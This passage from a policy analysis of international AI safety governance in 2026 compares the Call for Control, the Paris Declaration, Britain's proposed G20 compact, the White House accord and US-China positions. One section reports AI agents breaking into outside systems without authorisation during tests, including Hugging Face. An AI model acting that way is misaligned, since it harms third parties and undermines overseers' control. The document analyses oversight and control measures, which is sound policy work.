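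Switzerland says it wants continuity. Its president, Guy Parmelin, visited New Delhi in October and called India a key partner for Geneva, according to Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). Switzerland also plans to work with the United Arab Emirates, which Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) names as the host for 2028. The three countries would probably help most by agreeing on a short list of promises to check at each summit, starting with the companies' usage data.

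The summits are also getting further apart. Less than seven months passed between Bletchley and Seoul, then about nine before Paris and twelve before New Delhi. Geneva will follow sixteen months after New Delhi, and developers will have released several generations of models in that time. Norway and Finland chose not to wait, and launched their Call for Control at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, nine months before Geneva.

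## Getting heads of government to agree on safeguards

Leaders can agree on a page of principles much faster than officials can negotiate a summit declaration. In the ten weeks from 21 September to 30 November 2026, Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration, the UN secretary-general asked for a global framework within a year, and Britain proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of large economies it will chair in 2027. The New Delhi summit had left out the risk of losing control of AI, and these leaders brought it back. But in most of what they signed, they either asked others to act or left the signers to decide how much to do.

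### The incidents behind the change

By the summer of 2026, AI agents were reaching real systems without permission. According to Aguirre (2026) in *Statement*, agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, during an OpenAI test. Helsinki Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic incidents fuel pressure for AI regulation* (2026) reported on 10 September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of agents entering outside systems without authorisation. AISI's July test had gone wrong in a similar way, with agents acting against real people and organisations.

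People inside the companies were also asking governments to step in. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in July more than 1,100 employees and executives called for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier AI if the risks outpaced human oversight. In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, also gave a public warning that week.

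Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, responded to the warnings by telling the news agency NTB that governments would have intervened if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported on 16 September that he was in close contact with colleagues abroad. Five days later, he and President Alexander Stubb of Finland published the Call.

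Støre's comparison also shows why he needed the other leaders. A government can intervene in an arms company because it usually licenses what the company makes and sells. Norway has no such power over OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The Call for Control

The Call is about 240 words long and ends with three demands, each addressed to a different group:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, with enough access for the evaluators to judge the risks.
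2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and see that every region can get expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

It is not clear what the leaders meant by "mandatory", the strongest word in the Call. They addressed the demand for testing to companies, which can adopt a rule for themselves and later drop it. Only a law could make testing mandatory in the usual sense, and the leaders did not promise to pass one. Even the EU's AI Act does not require the testing they called for.

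The incidents also complicate this demand, because OpenAI and AISI were both testing models when they lost control of the agents. More testing could bring more accidents unless testers also keep agents away from live systems, a condition the Call does not include.

The third demand is the most ambitious, but the leaders only asked states to "explore" it. Somebody would have to agree on the thresholds before an institution could convene states at one, and the national institutes have not done so. The leaders also did not say what the states would do once they met. The Call asks for much less than the company staff did in July, when they asked for a way to slow development.

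Newspapers and campaigners counted the signers differently. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*, counted 21 countries, and Aguirre counted 22. Foreign ministers, rather than heads of state or government, signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

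Eleven of the 20 countries are European, but the list also includes Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. It probably helped that the leaders promised to strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits, since that gap had been developing countries' main concern in New Delhi.

Stanciuc pointed out that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing from the Call's opening signers. France's absence was the headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The leaders left the Call open to further endorsements. Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone, which was also not an opening signer, later signed the Paris Declaration, which credits the Call with helping to lay the groundwork for cooperation. Signing the declaration gives the Call some support but does not commit these countries to its three demands.

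### The United Nations track

Norway and Finland launched the Call on the Monday of the General Assembly's opening week, when many leaders were in New York. The same day, a UN-backed scientific panel on AI warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". On Tuesday, António Guterres used his farewell address as secretary-general to call for "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

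France convened the UN Security Council on Wednesday 23 September to hear from AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments for safeguards, according to the Associated Press account published by ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common testing standards. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also spoke.

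OpenAI and Anthropic can give their models to outside testers without a UN decision, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without British testing only three weeks earlier. Still, a company could fairly want a common rule, because it would keep competitors from gaining time by skipping the tests.

The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not ignore the executives' warnings "because they are right", and promised to seek a single set of global standards through the G20. The American representative objected to new governance structures, and the Chinese representative objected to blocs that make countries take sides.

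In November Guterres asked states to create a global safety framework within a year, according to Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026). His term ends in December 2026, so the deadline will fall under his successor. A year is probably enough to write a declaration or set up a panel, but not to bring a treaty into force, judging by the Council of Europe's slow progress with its convention on AI.

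### The Paris Declaration

President Emmanuel Macron negotiated with the companies as well as with other leaders. About 50 people took part in his meeting on 9 November, many by video, including Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also joined, but the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

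The list that the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the next day has nine countries and nine companies:

- **Countries:** Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia

Many news reports give six countries and ten companies, the totals in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the day of the meeting. Unlike the Dutch list, the Canadian list omits Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and includes a tenth company, Sakana AI. The declaration was open to new endorsements, which explains the extra countries on the Dutch list but not why Sakana is missing from it. The Canadian list also names four civil-society signers, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero.

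The wording also differs between versions. In Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and in the Dutch version, the signers see an urgent need for results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version leaves out verification, which is probably the hardest of the four to deliver. The Canadian text may be an earlier draft, but anyone who wants to hold Canada to the declaration would first need to find out which text its prime minister signed.

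The signers made three main commitments. The first is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The second is accountability for everyone involved in AI, according to their role. The third is information sharing, with rapid alerts about serious incidents. Some of the promises under these headings are firm, but others are much weaker.

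| Subject | What the signers promise | What weakens it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test results | To publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | The text does not define "non-sensitive" |
| Disclosure | Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | No date or level of detail |
| Outside testing | Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent experts | Only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
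| Shutdown | Developers will build ways to shut models down, even during training and internal use | Covers only operations within the developer's control |
| Safety standards | Strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise | Means little where an authority has no standards |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer secure and confidential channels | Covers concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds |
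| Alerts | To share information and set up early warning | The signers only "recognize the value" of better reporting arrangements |
| Liability | Nothing definite | Governments "recognize the need" for clearer laws on large-scale damage |
| Removal of safeguards from open-weight models | Nothing definite | Developers "acknowledge" the risk |

The shutdown promise is the most useful of the promises because it applies before a model is released, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and because an outsider could ask a company to demonstrate its shutdown mechanism. It does not help with open-weight models, because a developer cannot switch off a copy that somebody else has downloaded. Several of the signers, including Mistral, publish such models.

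The companies conceded least on outside testing. Besides the condition in the table, their support for evaluators has to be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that repeated what Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 could say that British testing was not appropriate in that case, and nobody could show that it had broken its commitment. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed this text seven weeks after asking for mandatory testing in the Call. They probably accepted the weaker wording to get the companies' signatures.

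The alerts also need a lot of work. The signers agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism would help, and they did not say what counts as a serious incident, whom to warn or how quickly. By contrast, a cybersecurity bill that the British government plans to pass would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours or face fines. The Paris signers could use that rule as a starting point for AI incidents.

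### What the critics want instead

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, called the Paris Declaration too weak to be effective. The text supports this view, since it sets no deadlines, penalties or shared limits on risk.

Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, made a broader complaint after the UN week in September. He welcomed the calls for coordination but wanted every country to act immediately by:

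- licensing AI systems before companies develop them and again before release
- making companies liable for harm, and their executives criminally liable if it is significant
- halting work on the most dangerous capabilities
- shutting companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements out of the market

He was most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with little or no human involvement. Others go further and demand a worldwide stop to frontier development, as reported in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

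Macron gave a much more favourable account of Paris. He said he had obtained commitments "from everyone" to improve independent and public evaluation, share alerts and make developers more responsible. He overstated the result, because he left out the conditions on independent evaluation and because "everyone" at the meeting included Bessent, whose government did not sign.

The declaration itself contains a more modest defence, that the signers were laying foundations. Governments do need agreed tests and a common definition of an incident before they can write good laws about either. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, similarly defended his own four principles as the start of a conversation in which governments would be "all talking the same language".

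The critics are right that a company could keep most of these promises without changing much. But most signers could not enforce some of Aguirre's measures. The Netherlands, for example, can keep a company out of the Dutch market but cannot stop a training run in California. If a small country required a licence, the company might choose not to release its model there.

The nine governments could still use the declaration to pass stricter laws. The companies promised "strict compliance" with standards set by national authorities, so they would find it awkward to argue that a government should not set any. That promise may prove the most valuable sentence in the text if any of the governments uses it.

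### Comparing the three memberships

The Call has political support, the Paris Declaration has promises from companies, and the Network has people who can test models. A country that belonged to all three could press for safeguards, hold companies to their promises and check the results. The table lists every member of at least one group, sorted by which of the three it belongs to. It uses the Call's opening signers and the Dutch list for the Paris Declaration, and counts the European Union as one member.

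| Call for Control | Paris Declaration | Network | Members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Canada |
| Yes | Yes | No | Bahrain, Finland, Netherlands, Norway |
| Yes | No | Yes | Australia, European Union, Kenya, Singapore |
| No | Yes | Yes | Britain, France, Japan |
| Yes | No | No | Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Latvia, Moldova, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
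| No | Yes | No | Sierra Leone |
| No | No | Yes | South Korea, United States |

Of the 26 countries in the table, only Canada belongs to all three groups. Finland and the Netherlands belong to two, and the EU represents them in the third, the Network. Canada's membership in all three could make it a useful go-between, though its institute has no recorded model runs in any of the Network's joint tests.

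The largest gap is that many of the leaders who want testing govern countries outside the Network of institutes that do it. Of the Call's 20 countries, four are members in their own right, eight are represented through the EU, and eight, including Norway, have no seat. Støre helped start the campaign for trusted evaluation in every region, but his government depends on agreements like the one it made with Britain in November. The eight countries without a seat would clearly benefit if the Network published rules for admission, which it has not done.

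By contrast, Britain, France and Japan all have institutes and signed in Paris, but were not among the Call's opening signers. They did not necessarily object to it. Britain was already planning its own agreement for the G20, and France was about to convene the Security Council, so each may have preferred a text it could lead. The Call thus opened without Britain, which has the strongest testing institute outside the United States.

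The European Commission's absence from Paris matters because its AI Office enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. The signers promised to comply with standards from "competent national authorities". France, Finland and the Netherlands signed, but none of them can use the AI Office's powers alone. Companies that sell in the EU have to obey the AI Act anyway, so the Commission's absence affects alerts and shared test results more than companies' legal obligations.

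South Korea's absence from both lists of signers is harder to explain, because it hosted the Seoul summit and belongs to the Network. It would be one of the most useful countries to recruit because it has an institute and a law on AI.

Some of these gaps would be easy to close, because both texts were left open to new signers and a government that has signed one would struggle to explain why it objects to the other. If Britain, France and Japan signed the Call, and Australia, Kenya and Singapore signed the Paris Declaration, the number of countries that belong to all three groups would rise from one to seven.

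### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

Burnham had wanted to broker a global agreement since at least September, when he said that the biggest decisions about AI belonged to governments rather than technology companies (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). He set out the details on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

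Burnham read the committee parts of a letter he had just received from AISI. AISI wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but described itself as "highly uncertain". Burnham was less cautious and spoke of "a dangerous tipping point".

He also told the MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of that increase could come from victims recognising AI more often, but the rise helps explain why he raised the subject when he did.

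Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) lists four guardrails for the compact:

1. **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. **Transparency:** developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. **Independent checks:** outside experts can establish whether developers are managing the risks.
4. **AI for good:** the technology serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the wrong hands.

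The first two largely repeat what companies promised in Paris. The third could go much further, because Burnham told the committee that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", which the written announcement does not mention. Recursive self-improvement would happen inside a company, possibly months before the company released anything, so pre-deployment testing could come too late. An expert working in the lab would have a better chance of noticing it.

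That expert would also need the right to report what they saw. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham on AI, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on the company. Developers have secrets to protect, but a compact that let each company decide what the public may read would give little assurance. Governments could receive the full report even when the public version is redacted.

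The fourth guardrail may be the hardest to agree on. Burnham wants developers to concentrate their models "in the hands of good actors", which is impossible if anyone can download them. At the Security Council, China's ambassador urged countries to promote open-source models. The companies in Paris also wanted to preserve the benefits of open-weight development while addressing its risks.

AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain will take over the presidency. British officials can then negotiate during 2027, up to the Manchester summit described in IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). Starting with a technical draft is sensible because it gives governments something specific to argue about, whereas the text on security in New Delhi was too vague for anyone to object to.

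Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. This is the most direct response so far to the Call's demand for trusted evaluation in every region, and it would particularly help countries with no institute. But AISI already has little time to test each new model, so it could not run many tests at the request of twenty governments. It would probably help more governments by training their officials to interpret its results.

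The G20 is harder to persuade than the audience in Paris. Of its 19 member countries, eight have signed the Call or the Paris Declaration: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Africa and Türkiye. The eleven that have signed neither include the two leading AI powers, whose support Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) considers necessary, as well as Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Korea. The group normally works by consensus, so one reluctant member can weaken the wording, as the companies apparently did in Paris.

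Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the British government is putting off its own AI law because it wants an international deal first, although MPs are pressing for stronger oversight at home. Waiting avoids passing a law that the compact might soon contradict. But if the talks fail, Britain could end 2027 with neither a compact nor a law, and AISI would still depend on companies to volunteer their models. The government could reduce that risk by drafting a bill during the negotiations. The draft would also show other countries what the four guardrails look like as legal duties.

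## Working with the United States and China, or without them

American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, but neither government signed the Call for Control or the Paris Declaration. The United States accepts voluntary texts and opposes new bodies to govern AI. China wants a global framework centred on the United Nations and objects to small groups of allies. A coalition that wants either country to join has to decide what it would give up in return. If it goes ahead without them, it needs another way to influence their companies.

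### What the United States will sign

The United States used its 2026 G20 presidency to argue against new institutions. A White House official said the country would press other members not to set up AI oversight bodies, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). G20 ministers were then meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and on 2 September they agreed on a joint text. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced it in *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026).

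*G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* (2026) lists AI, research, intellectual property, workforce training and supply chains among the framework's subjects. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) describes the policies as a way to speed up innovation, investment and growth. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) sums up the result as an American success in securing "light-touch" regulation.

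Since this was a consensus statement, China accepted it too. When Britain takes over the G20 presidency, the group's ministers will have just agreed on a text about growth, and Britain would use its compact to ask the same governments to add safeguards.

The United States has been more flexible on narrow subjects. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the leaders of the G7, which includes the United States, called for a safer digital space for children. Their commitments include building safety into products from the start, adapting chatbots to the user's age and acting together against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They also discussed sharing information about incidents. But their texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process, although its reporting framework for companies had been updated in May. Companies can still report under the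 framework, but they have less reason to do so carefully if leaders ignore it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Chinese state radio outlined its four layers of control in CNR's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026):

1. The company sets up controls and monitoring, partly to stop its models from breaking into computer systems.
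2. An internal team keeps the controls working and corrects problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses how well they work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board makes sure that the company fixes any problem they find.

The companies also agreed to monitor their models' abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and to meet regularly to develop standards. The first layer covers the kind of incident that led to the Call eight days earlier. The American government therefore seems willing to address part of the loss-of-control problem, as long as companies do the work.

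The accord's obvious weakness is enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding", but it sets no penalties. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he also said the companies would be "policing each other". Competitors have a reason to expose one another's failures, but they also share an interest in avoiding a scandal that would bring regulation, so they may keep quiet.

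Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee the accord (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The accord also leaves room for a law, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Duball expects the United States to stick to self-regulation for now (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

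The accord includes Google and Meta, which did not sign in Paris. It is also firmer on outside scrutiny in one respect, because the companies promised to bring in an auditor, without the Paris condition that this be "appropriate". However, the auditor is to assess a company's controls rather than test what its models can do.

None of the four layers gives foreign governments a role, but these governments could still ask the six companies for the auditors' findings, a smaller request than asking for a new model. Foreign governments know less about the separate framework for government review of new models that companies accepted in August. The administration did not plan to publish that framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), so allies cannot see which models it covers or what would trigger a review.

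### Pax Silica and the November pact

The United States has put more diplomatic effort into supply chains than into safety agreements. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed the first Pax Silica declaration on 12 December 2025. It is mainly about secure technology supply chains, though it also calls trustworthy AI systems essential (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources: *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025). It followed earlier attempts to compete with China in this area, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*.

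The group quickly grew to include 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan by its second summit in June 2026, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. At that summit, 35 economies also signed a declaration on AI policy. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the declaration as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A signatory that later wanted to make testing compulsory could expect the US government to remind it of this commitment.

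On 15 November ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (Park, 2026), they promised to step up protection of sensitive AI technologies that could give hostile actors a significant military or intelligence advantage. They also proposed working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience.

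*UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signers: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Early reports, including EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), followed the Financial Times in giving nine. Park's list of nine leaves out Singapore. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign the following week, but later accounts still give ten signers.

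It is unclear how much the members will do. In March the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this money Congress had approved or the department had spent. It also noted that the declaration does not specify how members will carry out their commitments.

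The Pax Silica declaration aims to protect AI from theft. This overlaps with the aim of the Call and the Paris Declaration, which is to protect people from AI, since someone who stole a model's weights could remove its safeguards. Joining Pax Silica has not stopped governments from signing safety agreements. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed 21 members in June, counting the EU as one, and 11 of them have since signed the Call or the Paris Declaration. They include Norway and Finland, which wrote the Call.

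### What China wants

China's vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, set out his government's position in Chapel Hill. He cited Xi Jinping's appeal at the 2026 World AI Conference for countries to align their strategies, rules and technical standards and to agree soon on a global framework. Jiang wanted the UN to be the main channel for setting standards. He also called open source an effective way to narrow the digital divide, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026).

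This position suits China commercially, because its developers lead in open-weight models. It also appeals to governments that want cheap AI and a say in decisions about it, as many did in New Delhi. It creates a difficulty for a safety coalition, because China would probably resist any agreement that treated open release as a danger in itself.

In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely home. The United States, however, has asked the G20 not to create a new international body. Other governments would also have to consider whether a body based in China could judge Chinese developers impartially, and China might ask the same about the Network.

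China does not belong to the Network, but Chinese universities and research institutes formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in early 2025 as a counterpart to the national institutes, so the Network would have a Chinese organization to talk to. The Network's British and American members currently test Chinese models such as Kimi K3 without China taking part. They get some information about the models this way, but Chinese officials have little reason to trust the results.

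In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), China's state-run Science and Technology Daily attacked the declaration as an "exclusive small circle" that politicises and blockades the supply chain. The ten governments signed it four days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, which probably made the reaction worse. Park saw the signing as an American attempt to check China's influence while China controls the supply of rare earths, metals that advanced industries need.

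The United States and China have agreed on AI risk before. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that people, rather than AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. At least some officials were talking in 2026, when Jiang met the head of the American delegation in Chapel Hill.

| Text | United States | China | Main subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Risks of frontier AI |
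| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | Yes | No | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | No | Yes | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Sharing AI's benefits |
| G20 ministers' statement, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Innovation and growth |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | No | No | Testing and international oversight |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Yes | No | Protecting AI technology and supply chains |
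| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | No | No | Safety commitments by governments and companies |

Since Bletchley, the United States and China have both accepted a text only when it was about the benefits of AI or economic growth. A safety agreement that both could sign would probably have to be voluntary, be open to every country and create no new institutions. Such an agreement could still include useful measures, such as a common definition of a serious incident or a contact point for warnings, but not the institution that the Call asked states to explore.

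### Seeking both powers first

Chatham House thinks Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but needs the United States and China to take part. An agreement without China would not cover Chinese open-weight models, which are close behind American models. Each government can also cite the other as a reason not to slow down, and only an agreement that includes both removes that excuse.

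Insisting that the United States and China both take part from the start leads to delay, or to a text so weak that it changes nothing. Both countries signed the New Delhi text because it left out dangerous models altogether. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the harm from doing nothing is too great to ignore. If so, a government that insists on including both powers from the start may have to wait for a disaster to get an effective agreement.

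Supporters of this approach can answer that a crisis is a bad time to start drafting. Officials could now prepare a short agreement on something both governments fear, such as AI agents breaking into military systems, and have it ready when the politics change. The nuclear statement is a modest precedent, since it was one narrow promise and required no inspections.

Britain's presidency can also be compared with the G20's response to the financial crisis. G20 leaders first met in November 2008, and five months later Britain hosted them in London. They agreed on a $1.1 trillion programme of support for the world economy and set up the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. Optimists can point out that the leaders, including those of the United States and China, acted within months and without a treaty. The board still has no legal power over its members, and relies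 on common standards and reviews of how members apply them. An AI agreement could work in a similar way.

But the conditions in 2009 were far better for a deal. Banks had already failed, so nobody had to be persuaded of the danger. Governments could act with existing tools, including public money, banking supervision and the International Monetary Fund. They also had a common interest in recovery, because one country's spending helped another's exporters. In AI, a government that shows restraint may fear helping its rival. The G20's members created a new oversight body in 2009, but by 2026 the group's host was campaigning against new ones.

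The 2009 summit is therefore a better guide to the form of an agreement than to its likelihood. It may also offer a small way round the American objection. According to Faegre Drinker's briefing, the chair of the Financial Stability Board has warned about the risks that frontier AI poses to financial stability. The G20 could ask the board to examine those risks without creating anything new, although this would cover only the financial system.

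### Starting with Washington

Other governments have a practical reason to deal with the United States first, because it can influence the companies that matter most. It brought six of them to the White House to sign the accord, and AISI regained early access to new models only when the US government changed its position. A government that wants its experts to see the next model before release can hardly ignore that influence.

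Pax Silica is the obvious forum for this approach. Bean acknowledges that critics find it non-binding, unfocused and centred on American interests, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico, but he still considers it the best-placed group of its kind. Its new working group on technology security could discuss topics such as how companies protect model weights and how quickly members should warn each other of a theft. Six of the ten San Francisco signers also belong to the Network, so their institutes already know each other.

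The main objection is that Washington may use its partners' cooperation for its own aims and offer little on safety. It asked for supply-chain security and pro-growth policies, and got both. Beijing would also see a safety coalition that grew out of Pax Silica as a branch of an anti-Chinese alliance, which would make it harder to bring China in later. Canada and France, two of the most active governments on AI safety, did not sign in San Francisco.

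American policy is less settled than the official position suggests. In early September 2026, Faegre Drinker's briefing described a proposed "AI Kill Switch Act", a response to hacks by rogue models, and the accord allows for later legislation. If American politicians move towards binding rules, allies already working with the United States could influence them. But American policy towards allies can also change within weeks, so a partner should get any promise in writing and avoid building its whole policy on it.

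### A coalition of middle powers

Middle powers could build their own frontier models, as the Uppsala researchers propose, but it would be cheaper to use what they already have as leverage over American and Chinese developers.

| Source of leverage | Who has it | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A large market | European Union | A company can keep its best model out of the market |
| The chip supply chain | Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | All four belong to Pax Silica, and restrictions would hurt their own companies |
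| Researchers | Britain, Canada, France and others | AI companies can pay more than governments |
| Trusted testing | AISI and other Network members | Early tests need the developer's permission |

The chip supply chain is, in theory, the most powerful of these. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI processors use, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the processors. Governments that jointly controlled these supplies could make safety testing a condition of sale.

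In practice they are unlikely to try. All four already take part in Pax Silica, an American plan for the same supply chain. South Korea has signed neither of the autumn's safety declarations, and Taiwan's participation would make China less willing to join. A threat to withhold chips could also lead the United States to retaliate over trade or defence, areas in which most of these governments depend on it.

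Anton Leicht's point that other countries lack leverage is mostly right about threats, but it is weaker for standards, since companies benefit from having one set to meet. On 11 June 2026 the standards bodies of Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and South Korea signed a memorandum to gain more influence over international AI rules. *5 nations sign AI alliance pact to shape global tech rules* (Jhoo, 2026) presents the memorandum as a response to the rivalry between the United States and China. All five countries belong to the Network, so they could turn its advice on testing into standards that buyers and regulators use.

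This would work best where a government is a large customer. If the five countries' health services and ministries bought only AI systems that had passed an agreed test, developers would have a commercial reason to have their systems tested. The arrangement would not require companies to accept foreign inspectors or governments to threaten Washington. Its weakness is that the test would usually come after a model's release.

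The United States and China might also each find it easier to join a coalition led by middle powers than one led by the other. China could hardly call the coalition an American bloc if its members had declined to let the United States write the rules. But the coalition would need to be open to both countries on the same terms, and that is harder to claim because Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Korea signed in San Francisco.

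### Keeping to technical exchange

Institutes can avoid much of this by sticking to measurement. The United States stayed in the Network through a change of president, two name changes and the argument over access to models. NIST employees can compare test methods with Japanese or British colleagues without anyone having to agree on global governance. The work is also cheap, and any future agreement will depend on it.

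However, cooperation on measurement is also political. The American-Japanese technology deal of October 2025 refocused the partnership between the two countries' institutes on "metrology and standards innovation". The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) presents this as part of a deal that advances American interests through coordinated AI exports. Metrology, the science of measurement, is a good subject for the two institutes, but politicians chose it for them and could also end the work.

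Second, good measurements do not oblige anyone to act. AISI measured rapid progress in AI models' hacking abilities throughout 2026, and developers still released the models, usually with added safeguards. An institute that avoids politics entirely also has nobody to ask for help when a company refuses it access.

Defenders of technical exchange would say that this asks too much of technical staff, whose job is to give ministers reliable facts. That seems fair, and it suggests that technical exchange should accompany one of the other strategies. It could also be extended to China with little risk. Network members and Chinese researchers could start by running the same public test on the same open-weight model and comparing their scores, as the first three institutes did with Llama in 2024. Both sides would learn whether they could trust each other's results without having to share secrets.

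### Which strategies can be combined

Britain is trying all four approaches. It wants both powers in its G20 compact, signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, joined the middle powers' standards pact and coordinates the Network. These efforts are mostly compatible, since most of the texts are non-binding and cover different subjects. The main conflict is between leading a supply-chain group aimed largely at China and asking China to accept a British draft on safety.

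The order of the talks could reduce that conflict. If Britain agreed on a complete text with its allies and then showed it to China, Chinese officials would have good reason to treat it as the work of another small circle. They might respond better to an early draft limited to definitions, test methods and incident warnings, which Britain could send to Washington and Beijing at the same time. The middle powers could meanwhile start using the same standards in their own purchasing. The standards would then be in use even if the G20 talks failed, and American and Chinese companies that wanted to sell to the middle powers would already be taking the tests.

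## Checking whether promises are kept

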